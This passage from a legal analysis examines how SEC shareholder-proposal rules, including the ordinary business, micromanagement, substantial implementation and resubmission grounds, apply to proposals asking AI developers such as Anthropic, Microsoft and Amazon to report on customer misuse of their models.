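If most independent shareholders voted for a report on misuse, the trustees might still take the vote as evidence that the board was disclosing too little. They have the power to replace a majority of the board, but it is unclear whether they would use it for this reason. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and argues that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

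Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which can exempt it from some requirements for independent directors but not from Rule 14a-8.

### Protection or lack of accountability?

The case for founder control is that public shareholders may threaten safety. A developer that delays a model to run more tests gives up revenue, so its investors might prefer directors who would release it sooner. Anthropic's founders each own a small part of the company and, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, would have only a limited voice without special shares. In a passage that Wise quotes, the company says its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

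In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives Twitter's sale to Elon Musk as an example of what can go wrong. He argues that the price was so high that the directors' fiduciary duties would have required them to sell even if they had thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Directors of such a company would have more freedom to refuse an offer. Founder control, by contrast, stops shareholders from replacing directors who do refuse.

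This argument depends heavily on who the founders are. The same votes would protect them if they decided to weaken the company's safeguards, and Zuckerberg's control of Meta protects whatever priorities he has. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press (in a story carried by ABC News) that the "real test" comes when the public benefit is costly. She wondered whether competition would lead Anthropic and OpenAI to rethink some of their guardrails. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, similarly urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

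Anthropic's trust is meant to address this worry, and it is a check that Meta lacks. But the founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls relying on five people for such decisions "a gamble of sorts" on their character. He also found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model, so outsiders have trouble telling when the trustees should step in.

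Founder control looks easier to defend for decisions than for disclosure. If shareholders could order Anthropic to release a model, there would be good reason to fear they might choose profit over safety. A report on how the company tests for misuse doesn't give them that power, and without one they have to trust that the founders are good stewards. A founder might object that disclosure helps attackers, but that is a reason to leave out sensitive details, which most proposals already allow. A founder might also object that disclosure leads to pressure, but this is harder to justify when the company's structure is designed to withstand pressure.

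Even without a shareholder vote, Delaware law requires public benefit corporations to give their shareholders a statement at least every two years on how they have promoted their stated benefit. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, and facts based on those standards. For Anthropic, whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI, this would be a natural place to report on misuse. But the board chooses the standards, so it could comply by describing charitable giving and scientific uses of its models and say very little about what happens when a customer breaks the rules.

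## What counts as ordinary business, and when a social issue overrides it

A shareholder who wants to know more about misuse than the board publishes can propose a report on it. The company's most natural objection is that handling misuse is the managers' job. Rule 14a-8(i)(7), the ordinary business exclusion, lets a company omit a proposal that "deals with a matter relating to the company's ordinary business operations". That description fits almost everything an AI developer does, including its staff's daily decisions about which customers to accept, which requests a model should refuse and which accounts to close.

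But under a long-standing SEC exception, a proposal about an everyday matter stays on the ballot if it focuses on a policy issue so significant that it "transcends" the company's daily business. Whether a misuse proposal reaches a vote usually depends on this exception, and the SEC, its staff and the courts have disagreed for decades about what makes an issue significant enough.

### Napalm at Dow Chemical

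In March 1968 Dr. Quentin Young wrote to Dow Chemical about napalm, the thickened petrol that US forces were dropping in Vietnam. Young chaired the Medical Committee for Human Rights, a civil rights group that had been given five Dow shares. He wanted shareholders to vote on asking the board for a charter change that would limit napalm sales to buyers who gave "reasonable assurance" that they would not use it on people. Like the Microsoft filers today, Young worried about what a customer would do with a product after buying it.

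Dow replied that the proposal had come too late for that year's meeting, and in January 1969 it said it would omit the proposal from the next proxy statement too. The committee then revised its proposal to ask for a charter amendment against making napalm at all. It conceded that managers could choose Dow's customers, but insisted that shareholders could decide what the company made. Dow refused again. The SEC's staff issued a no-action letter, and the Commission approved the decision.

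Dow's two reasons for excluding the proposal were in tension. It argued that choosing products and customers was ordinary business, and that the proposal promoted a general political or social cause, which was then a separate ground for exclusion. In *Medical Committee for Human Rights v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1970), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that companies could use the two grounds to exclude practically any proposal as either "too general" or "too specific".

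The judges did not object to the ordinary business exclusion itself, but they doubted that it covered napalm. The SEC had adopted the exclusion in 1954 and told Congress that it followed state corporate law, which leaves ordinary business problems to the board because shareholders can't practically solve them at a meeting. But Delaware law let a company amend its charter to change the nature of its business, and Dow had not explained why this amendment would be different.

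Dow's managers had also weakened their own case by saying publicly that they kept making napalm in spite of business considerations, not because of them. Napalm earned little and hurt recruitment, but they thought making it was right. The court accepted that managers need freedom in day-to-day business judgment, but not that they may run large companies as "personal satrapies" to carry out their own moral views. It saw no reason to think managers were better qualified than shareholders to decide a moral question.

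The court held only that it could review what the Commission had done, and it sent the case back for a proper explanation without putting the proposal on the ballot. The SEC appealed to the Supreme Court. During the appeal, Dow printed the proposal in its 1971 proxy statement, still maintaining that it could have left it out. Less than 3% of voting shareholders supported the proposal, which allowed Dow to exclude it for the next three years. In January 1972 the Supreme Court held that no live dispute remained and vacated the judgment, which deprived it of legal force. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that Dow should not be able to end the case by giving way once while reserving the right to refuse again.

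*Medical Committee*, the napalm case, is therefore not binding, though its reasoning can still persuade. It would help a proponent most at an AI developer whose executives defend a decision on moral or patriotic grounds. If an executive says the company sells models to the armed forces because democracies need them, shareholders can judge that reason as well as managers can. The case would help much less if the executive says the contract is profitable and the risks are manageable.

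### The Commission's exception

In the 1976 release that endorsed proposals worded as requests, the Commission acknowledged that companies had used the ordinary business exclusion to omit some very important proposals. Its example was a proposal that a utility not build a nuclear power plant. The staff had treated such proposals as ordinary business, but the Commission now thought the economic and safety stakes were too large for that. It wanted companies to use the exclusion only for mundane matters that raised no substantial policy question.

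The nuclear example fits the release of a very capable AI model quite well, since that decision can also carry large economic and safety stakes. It fits misuse controls less well, because a utility decides only once whether to build a plant, while a developer adjusts its filters and reviews suspicious accounts all the time.

The staff applied the exception case by case until 1992, when they stopped applying it to proposals about general employment policies. The restaurant chain Cracker Barrel had asked to exclude a proposal about its treatment of gay employees. According to the Federalist Society's *SEC To Revisit Social Activism and Shareholder Proposal Rule*, the staff decided that a link to a social issue would no longer take such employment proposals outside ordinary business. The Columbia Law Review article *Securities Regulation* describes this as a bright-line rule. Companies could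 predict how it would apply, but only because it treated proposals about discrimination the same way as proposals about holiday schedules.

The SEC proposed abandoning the Cracker Barrel position in 1997 and did so in 1998, after receiving more than 2,000 comment letters on its wider package of changes. The 1998 release sets out two considerations behind the exclusion, which Cooley's *SEC Staff Adopts Significant New Guidance Affecting Shareholder Proposals and Engagement* summarises. The first is the proposal's subject. Some tasks are so fundamental to running a company day-to-day that shareholders could not, as a practical matter, oversee them directly. The Commission's examples included hiring and firing, the quality and quantity of production, and the choice of suppliers. A proposal about such a task generally survives if it focuses on a sufficiently significant social policy issue. The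 second consideration is micromanagement, which can justify excluding a proposal even on a significant issue.

That wording left open whether an issue had to matter to the company in particular or only to society. In 2009 the staff wrote in Staff Legal Bulletin 14E that there must be a sufficient "nexus", or connection, between the proposal and the company (Mayer Brown, 2021). The staff traced this requirement to the 1998 release, according to Gibson Dunn's *The Pendulum Swings (Far)*.

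### Guns at Wal-Mart

The leading court decision on the exception came from a dispute between Wal-Mart and one of its shareholders, Trinity Wall Street, an Episcopal parish in New York. After a gunman killed children and staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, Trinity objected that Wal-Mart sold guns with high-capacity magazines at about a third of its 3,000 stores but refused to sell music that depicted mass killings.

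Trinity asked for Wal-Mart's board to oversee, and report publicly on, the company's standards for deciding whether to sell products that especially endangered public safety, could substantially damage Wal-Mart's reputation, or would offend the family and community values behind its brand. It did not ask Wal-Mart to stop selling the guns. The SEC's staff allowed Wal-Mart to exclude the proposal in 2014. A federal trial court in Delaware sided with Trinity, reasoning that the proposal concerned the board's oversight and did not dictate what to sell. Wal-Mart appealed, and the Third Circuit ruled in its favor in *Trinity Wall Street v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2015).

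The appeals court first asked what the proposal was really about. Posner (2015), quoting the opinion, reports that the majority looked past the request for board oversight to its "ultimate consequence", a possible change in how Wal-Mart chose its products. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, anyone could avoid the exclusion by asking for a review. A court following this approach would treat a request for a report on AI safeguards as a proposal about the safeguards themselves, so asking only for a report would not by itself avoid the exclusion.

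Choosing products is plainly ordinary business for a retailer, so Trinity needed the exception. The majority applied a two-step test:

1. Does the proposal focus on a significant policy issue?
2. Does that issue also transcend the company's ordinary business?

Trinity's proposal passed the first step but failed the second. The majority held that, to transcend ordinary business, an issue must be "divorced from how a company approaches the nitty-gritty of its core business". For example, a proposal that a supermarket evaluate its sales of sugary soda because of childhood obesity would be excludable, since deciding what to put on the shelves is the heart of the business. The majority viewed gun sales the same way. A proposal about discriminatory hiring at the supermarket would generally not be excludable. Managing staff is also a core function, but the majority thought discrimination was far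 enough removed from the essence of selling groceries.

Judge Patty Shwartz agreed that Wal-Mart could exclude the proposal but rejected the majority's second step. Shwartz argued that significance and transcendence are parts of one question in the 1998 release, where an issue is significant enough because it transcends daily business. The release allows proposals directly about production or suppliers if they focus on such an issue, and it does not require the issue to be separate from the business. Shwartz thought the majority had given companies "carte blanche" to exclude proposals on social issues tied to their core operations. Shwartz would have excluded Trinity's proposal for the narrower reason that it lacked focus. The proposal covered anything dangerous, embarrassing or offensive, whereas one solely about guns might have raised a significant issue.

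Shwartz's reading fits the release better. It also avoids the odd result that shareholders have the least say over harms caused by their company's core business. Under the majority's test, an AI developer could argue that deciding who may use its models, and for what, is as central to its business as stocking shelves is to Wal-Mart's.

The majority's opinion leaves room to distinguish an AI developer from a retailer. It addressed "major retailers of myriad products", which make small decisions about thousands of items, whereas a developer may have only a few important models. The majority also admitted that it had little guidance, invited the SEC to provide more, and noted that new guidance could displace its interpretation.

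The staff responded in October 2015 with Bulletin 14H, saying they would keep applying the exception in line with Shwartz's analysis. The bulletin settled how the staff would answer companies but could not overrule the court, so *Trinity* still binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Most proponents could ignore *Trinity* while the staff answered exclusion requests. Now that the staff have stopped, a proponent with a choice of courts has good reason to sue outside those states.

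### Significant to society or to the company

Between 2017 and 2019, while Jay Clayton chaired the SEC, the staff put more weight on whether an issue was significant to the individual company, and encouraged companies to include their board's analysis of that question. These analyses rarely worked. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Staff Reinstates Traditional Approach to Interpreting the Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2025) reports that one of the 25 companies that tried in 2019 succeeded, as did four of 19 in 2020 and five of 16 in 2021.

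In November 2021, under a new chair, Gary Gensler, the SEC staff changed the test in Bulletin 14L. They wrote that they had placed "undue emphasis" on an issue's significance to a particular company and would "no longer focus on determining the nexus" between the issue and the company, as quoted in Gunderson Dettmer's *New SEC Staff Guidance Reverses Course on Excludability of Shareholder Proposals*. They would instead consider whether a proposal raised issues with "a broad societal impact".

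The House Financial Services Committee complained in a 2023 report that companies now had to print every proposal with a broad societal impact, whatever their business. *Beyond the Pendulum* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) counters that the fear of irrelevant proposals was largely unfounded, because the staff had not repealed the separate rule that lets companies exclude them. That rule did remain in force, but Gibson Dunn explains that a court decision in the 1980s had made it very hard to use against proposals on social or ethical issues. The staff had tried to revive it in 2017, but Bulletin 14L reversed that too.

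On 12 February 2025 the SEC staff rescinded Bulletin 14L and issued Bulletin 14M. Cooley quotes the staff as saying they would now take "a company-specific approach in evaluating significance". The staff described "case-by-case" consideration of a company's circumstances as a key part of the analysis, so an issue could no longer count as significant for every company just because it mattered to society. They applied the new guidance to pending requests and let companies that relied on it file new requests after the usual deadline.

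In 2023, SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda said that relying on the agency's positions in this area was "akin to building a sand castle on the beach", according to the law firm Cooley (2025). Uyeda was acting chair when the staff issued 14M.

The bulletins explained how the staff would read the 1998 release. They did not amend it and have never bound a court. A company that files an exclusion notice today can argue for the 14M reading, but a proponent who sues can argue that 14L was closer to what the Commission meant.

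### How often companies won

The staff agreed to a much smaller share of companies' exclusion requests after Bulletin 14L. Gibson Dunn reports that the share was 70% in 2020 and 71% in 2021, but 38% in 2022, the first season under the new guidance. In 2025, when the staff issued Bulletin 14M partway through the season, the share was about 69%, according to Morrison Foerster.

The definition of significance probably does not explain the whole fall and recovery, because these rates cover every ground for exclusion, including missed deadlines and missing proof of ownership. Success on the substantial implementation ground, which companies use when they say they have already done what a shareholder proposed, fell from 55% in 2021 to 13% in 2022, although Bulletin 14L had not redefined that ground. The staff seem to have become less willing to grant exclusions in general.

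It is also hard to attribute the recovery to 14M alone. Gibson Dunn notes that the staff had already been agreeing more often that proposals micromanaged companies over the 18 months before the bulletin. And the staff never decided a full season of requests under 14M, because it stopped answering most of them in November 2025.

Both sides also changed what they filed. Proposals on environmental topics rose by more than 50% in 2022 and those on social policy by 20%, as proponents took advantage of 14L. Some of the new proposals may have been weaker than the old ones, which would have raised companies' success rate, yet it fell to 38%. Companies filed many more requests in 2025 than in 2024, perhaps with weaker arguments, which would have lowered the rate. The drop in 2022 is large enough to suggest that staff guidance mattered a great deal. These totals are not enough to determine how much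 the company-specific test mattered for a proposal on AI misuse.

### One proposal at two companies

To see how the tests differ, suppose a shareholder submits this proposal: "Shareholders request that the board publish a report, omitting proprietary information, on how the company prevents misuse of its AI, which uses it forbids, and how it responds to violations."

The shareholder sends the proposal to two companies. One builds frontier models, the most capable current AI models, and earns nearly all its revenue by selling access to them. The other is a supermarket chain that licenses such a model to answer customers' questions and predict how much milk to order.

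Both companies can say that the proposal concerns ordinary business. The developer's managers choose customers and safeguards, and the supermarket's managers choose software and decide how to use it. So the proposal needs the policy exception at both companies.

Under 14L, the staff would have asked whether AI misuse has a broad societal impact. The proponent could have pointed to fraud, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and the staff would very likely have said yes. They would have given the same answer for both companies because they no longer looked for a connection, or nexus, between the issue and the company's business. The supermarket could have argued that its grocery chatbot is of little use to criminals, but that would have been an argument about nexus. Its shareholders might therefore have voted on a request for a report that would have had very little to disclose.

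Under 14M, the supermarket's objection becomes a good argument. Its AI brings in little or no revenue of its own, and customers who misuse it can't do much harm. To keep the proposal on the ballot, the proponent would need evidence about this chain, perhaps that it uses AI to recognise shoppers' faces and that employees have abused the data. General evidence about the dangers of AI would probably not be enough.

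The developer is in a much weaker position. A serious case of misuse could drive away customers, bring lawsuits and prompt new regulation of its only important product. Listed companies have to describe their main risks in their annual reports, so the proponent may be able to quote the developer's own warning about misuse. If that warning says misuse could badly damage the business, the developer will struggle to convince a court that the issue isn't significant to it.

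Gibson Dunn gives a similar example. Under 14M, a gun maker might have to include a proposal on firearm regulation, though the staff have let a retailer that sells guns exclude such a proposal.

The *Trinity* majority's test would produce a different pattern again:

| Test | Frontier developer | Supermarket using AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14L: does the issue matter to society? | Probably stays on the ballot | Probably stays on the ballot |
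| 14M: does it matter to this company? | Probably stays on the ballot | Probably excluded |
| *Trinity* majority: is it separate from the core business? | At serious risk | Better chance than at the developer |

A close connection between AI misuse and the company's business helps the proponent under 14M but helps the company under the *Trinity* majority's test. A supermarket's use of AI is closer to the hiring example than to the soda example because it has little to do with choosing what food to sell, whereas the developer's rules on misuse help define its product.

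A proponent at a developer therefore has to show that misuse is important to the company without conceding that it is routine. In the Commission's nuclear example, whether to build a reactor is central to a utility's business, yet the Commission considered the decision too consequential to be ordinary. The developer would reply that its managers deal with misuse every day precisely because it is important. This reply has some force even under 14M, since an issue can matter enormously to a company and still be part of its daily work. Shwartz would answer that a proposal may deal with daily work if it focuses on a policy issue that outweighs that work.

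So 14M favours proposals at developers only in the sense that it restricts them much less than proposals at companies that merely use AI. Proposals at developers would probably have survived under 14L too. For an investor who wants safety disclosure from the few companies that build frontier models, losing the chance to vote on a proposal at, say, a supermarket that uses AI matters little. The test also pushes proponents to gather evidence about the specific company, which ought to improve their proposals.

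According to Gibson Dunn, a company can exclude a proposal requesting a report if the company is being sued over the same or a similar subject and the proposal would interfere with its litigation strategy. Under the company-specific approach, a victim's lawsuit may be the best evidence that misuse matters to a developer, but it may also give the developer grounds to exclude the proposal. The supermarket is much less likely to be able to use this exclusion.

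Amazon would be harder to classify, because it sells groceries but also builds AI models and rents them to other businesses. Amazon could respond to a proposal about "the company's AI" by discussing the software in its warehouses and shops. If the proposal were about misuse by its cloud customers, Amazon would find it much harder to avoid the connection to a major source of its profits.

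## Micromanagement and the other grounds for exclusion

A developer may be able to exclude a proposal about AI misuse for going into too much detail, even if misuse is a significant policy issue for the company. This objection, called micromanagement, is part of the ordinary business exclusion but concerns how a proposal asks for something, not its subject. In its 1998 release, the Commission described micromanagement as "probing too deeply into matters of a complex nature", where shareholders as a group can't make an informed judgment. It listed intricate detail and specific deadlines or methods as signs of the problem.

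Two SEC staff decisions from 4 March 2019 show how small the difference can be between a proposal that micromanages and one that does not. Shareholders of the oil and gas producer Devon Energy had asked for annual reporting on short-, medium- and long-term greenhouse gas targets in line with the Paris climate agreement. Shareholders of Anadarko Petroleum, another producer, had asked for a report on "if, and how" the company planned to reduce its contribution to climate change and align with the same agreement. The staff allowed Devon to exclude its proposal but did not allow Anadarko to do the same. They later explained that the Devon proposal in effect required the company to adopt targets, while the Anadarko proposal left managers free to decide whether to do anything.

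### How the staff moved the line

The staff took a stricter approach in October 2018 with Bulletin 14J. They wrote that a request for a report could also count as micromanagement if the report would be intricately detailed or if its substance concerned deadlines or methods for complex policies. A proponent therefore could not avoid the objection just by asking a developer to describe its safety tests rather than change them.

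A year later, in Bulletin 14K, the staff focused on how prescriptive a proposal was. A proposal micromanaged if it imposed a specific strategy, method, action, outcome or timeline in place of the judgment of managers and the board. The staff added that this applied even to advisory proposals, since boards generally consider how to carry out a request that wins a vote. This reasoning is weak, because a board that is free to refuse a request can still use its own judgment. A better defence of the test is that shareholders must vote yes or no on a fixed text. A list of AI tests written in June may be out of date by a December meeting, and shareholders can't amend it.

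Bulletin 14L loosened the test in November 2021. The staff stopped treating a method or timeline as micromanagement in itself and asked whether the level of detail unduly limited the board's discretion. To judge whether a matter was too complex for shareholders, they considered how sophisticated investors were, what data was available, how much public discussion there had been, and whether the proposal referred to established frameworks. Ballard Spahr (2021) notes that the staff cited their recent refusal to let ConocoPhillips exclude a request to set greenhouse gas targets. Two years earlier, they had let Devon exclude a proposal because it would in effect have required such targets.

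SEC staff were already growing stricter in 2023 and 2024, when they let companies exclude many social and environmental proposals of kinds they had previously protected, according to Proxy Preview's *2025 Update on SEC Rules for Shareholder Proposals* (2025), written by a lawyer who represents proponents. In February 2025, Bulletin 14M reinstated the micromanagement passages of Bulletins 14J and 14K word for word.

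According to Morrison Foerster, nearly 80% of ordinary business arguments in the 2025 season included a claim of micromanagement. About 40 of these succeeded and nearly as many failed. The excluded proposals included requests for reports on lobbying, although the staff had rejected a micromanagement argument against a nearly identical request in 2019.

Sanford Lewis and Khadija Foda of the Shareholder Rights Group, which defends proponents' rights, compared the 2025 decisions in an article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They concluded that shareholders could ask whether and how a company meant to jump higher, but not tell it how high. Some of the decisions they discuss fit this better than others:

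| The staff did not allow exclusion | The staff allowed exclusion for micromanagement |
| --- | --- |
| Ameren: have a third party assess whether the company's existing emissions targets match the Paris agreement | Targa Resources: report how the company intends to cut a specified range of emissions in line with the Paris agreement |
| Columbia Sportswear: adopt targets for reducing emissions, with managers choosing their scope | Mondelez: adopt a policy against deforestation, peatland destruction and exploitation |
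| Amazon: report how the company will meet its climate commitments as AI and data centres use more energy | Domino's Pizza: publish a plan for aligning emissions from its operations and value chain with its climate ambitions |

The Amazon and Domino's decisions are the hardest to reconcile because both proposals asked how a company would meet goals it had set for itself. Lewis and Foda wonder whether the staff thought Domino's had already disclosed enough.

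A proposal asking "whether and how" a developer tests its AI models for dangerous capabilities would be fairly safe under 14M. Asking the developer to give two outside laboratories 60 days with every model before release would be much riskier, since that sets a method and a timeline. Moving those details into the supporting statement wouldn't necessarily help, because the staff read a proposal as a whole. But a supporting statement can also make a request less prescriptive, as Columbia Sportswear's proponents did by leaving the scope of the targets to managers.

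### When a company says it has already done it

A company can rely on substantial implementation, Rule 14a-8(i)(10), without having done exactly what the proposal says. For decades, SEC staff compared a company's actions with the proposal's specific guidelines and language, according to an investor letter to the SEC that ICCR (2020) published.

A developer could respond item by item to the previous section's request for a misuse report. On preventing misuse, it could cite its safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. On forbidden uses, it could cite its customer terms, and on violations, a transparency report that mentions closing some accounts. If each document substantively addresses its item, the developer has a decent argument that it has already published the report in pieces, even if shareholders would learn nothing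 new from them.

The proponent could respond by asking how well the safeguards work, but a company could argue that it has already published that information too. Amazon did so in a January 2026 notice to the SEC, arguing that it had published narrative and numerical data on how effective its policies were for each of five workplace commitments that a proposal had singled out. An AI developer could similarly cite the share of harmful requests that its filters blocked in testing. The proponent would then have to explain why that figure is weak evidence of how much real customers misuse the system.

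A developer would have more trouble relying on its AI principles alone, because they state what it intends to do but don't show whether it has done it. Linde, an industrial gas company, had already disclosed its climate commitments and its lobbying when shareholders asked whether and how the two were aligned. The staff did not let Linde exclude the request as either ordinary business or substantially implemented. By the same logic, a developer that publishes its principles and announces its military contracts has not reported on whether the contracts comply with the principles.

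Proposals that ask a board only to "consider" something are much easier to satisfy. In 2025 shareholders asked several companies to consider abolishing their diversity programmes. At one, managers gave the board a presentation on the programme and its risks, the board decided to keep it, and the SEC staff agreed that the company had done what the proposal asked. Another company argued that it reviewed such policies every year and so had already considered the matter, but the staff weren't persuaded. A developer asked to "consider" outside testing of its models could probably comply in one board meeting, without publishing anything.

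*Shareholder Proposal No-Action Requests in the 2025 Proxy Season* (Gerber and Gim, 2025) reports that the staff accepted more than half of substantial implementation arguments that year, up from a third in 2024. In 2022 the Commission proposed making this ground harder to use, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

A developer whose disclosures fall short might still argue that the gap is too small to matter. In Bulletin 14K the staff encouraged boards to analyse the "delta", the difference between what a proposal requests and what the company has already done. If that difference raised no significant policy issue for the company, the proposal could be ordinary business even though the company had not substantially implemented it. The staff's example was a proposal asking a telecoms company to disclose more about its customer privacy policy, where its cybersecurity policy might already cover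 the same issues. Bulletin 14M did not reinstate this passage, but the staff said companies could still submit such an analysis if they thought it would help.

### Too vague or too detailed

The proponent of an AI safety report will find it hard to avoid both of these grounds. If she asks for "a report on AI safety", nobody can sensibly accuse her of micromanaging, but the company may say that its safety framework is already such a report. Even if the request reaches the ballot and passes, the board could respond with ten pages of principles. A request for failure rates on particular tests, the number of accounts closed each quarter and the time taken to close them would get her more useful information, and the company probably couldn't claim to have published it all already. But each item she adds makes the charge of micromanagement more plausible.

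The 2020 investors' letter made this complaint about climate change, arguing that the combination of the two grounds "forecloses greenhouse gas reduction proposals at fossil fuel companies". Lewis and Foda found the same overlap after 14M and wrote that it leaves proponents a "narrow and uncertain space". The judges in the napalm case had made a similar complaint about the two grounds that Dow used.

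Proponents face a real bind, but they can get out of it. The Linde proposal survived both objections, and about half of the micromanagement arguments in 2025 failed. Companies would say that a competent proponent can find the right level of detail. But she has to find it in advance, from decisions that even companies' lawyers call confusing, and a mistake can delay her by a year. A cautious proponent will tend to remove details until the proposal looks safe, and those details may have been what made the report worth requesting.

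### Economic relevance

Rule 14a-8(i)(5) is meant to let companies exclude proposals about a trivial part of their business. Most of the argument is about whether operations below its 5% thresholds are "otherwise significantly related" to the business.

The Commission adopted the 5% tests in 1983 because its staff had been protecting any proposal on a social or ethical issue if the company did any of the business in question, however little. Two years later, a federal trial court in Washington largely restored that protection. In *Lovenheim v. Iroquois Brands* (1985), a shareholder wanted the company to study whether its French supplier of pâté de foie gras force-fed geese cruelly. The pâté brought in $79,000 a year, out of total revenue of $141 million, and lost money. The court still barred the company from excluding the proposal, citing the proposal's "ethical and social significance".

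Under Bulletin 14M, the SEC staff stopped relying on *Lovenheim*. A proponent could still raise ethical concerns but had to connect them to a significant effect on the company's business, and the mere possibility of harm to its reputation was not enough. Even so, Morrison Foerster counts only four successes in about 21 attempts to use the ground in 2025, and companies had filed three of those four requests before the bulletin.

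Two of the 2025 decisions concerned human rights. The staff let one company exclude a request for a report on its supply chain in India, where it did little business. They did not let another company exclude a request about high-risk places including Russia and Ukraine, although its operations there were also small. Morrison Foerster suggests that the public backlash described in the second proposal made it harder to call the issue insignificant.

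AI as a whole is far too large a part of Microsoft's or Amazon's business for the economic relevance ground to apply. But a proposal about Microsoft's work for one army would probably fall below the thresholds, because five percent of the company's sales is well over $10 billion. The proponent would then need evidence of a wider effect, such as lawsuits, lost customers or staff leaving in protest. She could also ask about military customers in general and use the one army as an example. Gibson Dunn counts one attempt to use this ground against an AI proposal in the 2026 season.

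### False statements and vagueness

Rule 14a-8(i)(3), which lets companies exclude proposals containing false or misleading statements, also covers proposals so vague that neither shareholders nor the company could tell with reasonable certainty what they require. A developer would probably fail if it argued that "AI safety", "misuse" or "frontier model" has no agreed meaning, since Gerber and Gim found that no company succeeded with a vagueness argument in 2025. Vague wording therefore usually leads to a useless report rather than exclusion.

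Companies did succeed seven times that year by showing objectively that key factual statements were false. Proposals about AI misuse are vulnerable to this because they often rely on press reports about secretive customers. If a newspaper reports that an army stored surveillance data on a company's cloud, and the proposal says that the company's AI chose bombing targets, the company may be able to prove that the statement is false. Stating the newspaper's claim exactly and attributing it to the newspaper would help. A true statement can also become false after filing, for example if a proposal says that a developer has published no safety framework and the developer publishes one a month later.

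### Duplication and resubmission

Rule 14a-8(i)(11), the duplication ground, lets a company exclude the later of two similar proposals only if it will include the earlier one in its proxy materials. Duplication comes up most when many shareholders want the same thing. Gibson Dunn counted 27 requests in 2026 to exclude proposals for an independent board chair, nine of which relied on this ground. Two groups that both want a report on AI misuse would benefit from coordinating, because a mild proposal that arrives a day earlier could keep a much better one off the ballot. An opponent could also file a weak version first to block a stronger one.

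The resubmission ground, Rule 14a-8(i)(12), applies when shareholders have already voted on substantially the same subject within the past five calendar years, with the latest vote in the past three. Grogan-Fenn (2026) notes in *Amazon Shareholder Proposals* that the rule's thresholds, now 5%, 15% and 25% support, used to be 3%, 6% and 10%. If Microsoft's 2025 vote counts as the first on its misuse proposal, the vote on 8 December 2026 will need to reach 15% to prevent a third attempt from being excluded on this ground.

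These thresholds are much harder to reach where founders control the votes. If Mark Zuckerberg votes against a proposal at Meta, it needs about 38% of the other votes to reach 15% overall, and about 64% to reach 25%. At Alphabet, the equivalent figures are about 32% and 53%. Both companies can now exclude a request for a report on the use of outside data to develop AI. It won 9.9% at Meta in 2025 and 10.2% in 2026, and 12.4% and 12.3% at Alphabet in those years, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

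Changing the request may not save a proposal, as the American Baptist Home Mission Societies found at Amazon. In 2024 they asked for a report on how Amazon checks what its customers do with its technology (customer due diligence), and campaigned for it in Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation*. For the 2026 meeting they asked about "instances of misalignment" between Amazon's responsible AI policies and its sales of AI and cloud services. The 2026 proposal, which IPJC (2026) published, discusses deportations and cites Amazon's web page on responsible AI.

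Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* (2026) reports that Amazon excluded the new proposal because it addressed substantially the same subject matter as earlier ones. The 2024 proposal had won 16.8% of the vote, enough to allow resubmission after a first or second vote but not after a third.

The Baptists reasonably argued that a report on Amazon's compliance with its own AI policies differs from one on how it vets customers. Amazon also reasonably argued that both concerned harmful uses of its technology by governments, and the rule depends on subject matter rather than the exact request. The Commission's abandoned 2022 amendments would have favoured the Baptists by limiting this ground to proposals that sought the same objective by the same means. Under the current rule, the Baptists can't be sure until Amazon's 2028 meeting that the company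 can't use the 2024 result to exclude their proposal.

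## How SEC staff ruled on AI, human rights and weapons proposals

In 2019, when SEC staff still answered exclusion requests, Amazon also tried to keep the issue of customer misuse off its shareholder ballot, and that time it lost. The dispute was over Rekognition, a cloud service that recognises faces and objects in images. Its customers included police forces and businesses, and the American Civil Liberties Union said the software had misidentified 28 members of Congress.

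### Facial recognition at Amazon

Amazon received two proposals about Rekognition. Members of ICCR asked the board to prohibit sales to government agencies unless it concluded, from independent evidence, that the technology did not "cause or contribute to" actual or potential violations of civil and human rights (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2019). The investor John Harrington asked for an independent study of the danger to privacy and civil rights, the extent of sales to foreign governments, and the financial and operational risks.

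*Amazon must allow proposals on facial recognition technology and hate speech* (Nelson, 2019) describes three arguments Amazon made, including that Rekognition was economically irrelevant because it was one of 165 services on its cloud and fell well under the 5% thresholds. The proponents answered that the business could reach $23 billion and that distrust of it could spread to products like Alexa. Amazon also argued that Harrington's proposed study duplicated the proposed sales ban, which it had received earlier.

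Amazon's remaining argument, which matters most for AI developers, was that the proposals dealt with ordinary business because they described only what customers might do with Rekognition. Amazon said such misuse would break its terms of use, so the policy issue was too weakly connected to the company. The proponents pointed to public concern about facial recognition and to an Amazon spokesperson's call for regulation.

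The staff rejected all three arguments in correspondence dated 28 March 2019, according to Compliance Week. Amazon then appealed, arguing in part that Congress should decide policy on facial recognition. Writing for Reuters, Dastin and Kerber (2019) called the appeal unusual. Amazon took the appeal to the full Commission and lost on 3 April, according to *A Win for Shareholders* by Open MIC, a nonprofit that supports shareholder campaigns at technology companies.

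Any developer could repeat Amazon's argument about customers, since nearly all developers forbid harmful uses in their terms. The argument was weak because a company forbids a use when it expects some customers to try it, and the terms don't show how often customers try or whether the company notices. An Amazon executive had written that there were no reports of police misusing Rekognition, but shareholders couldn't check this independently, which was one reason to want a study.

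The 2019 decision is more useful to proponents than its age suggests, because the staff were then asking whether an issue was significant to the individual company, as they did again under Bulletin 14M. Amazon argued that customer misuse failed this test, and the staff disagreed.

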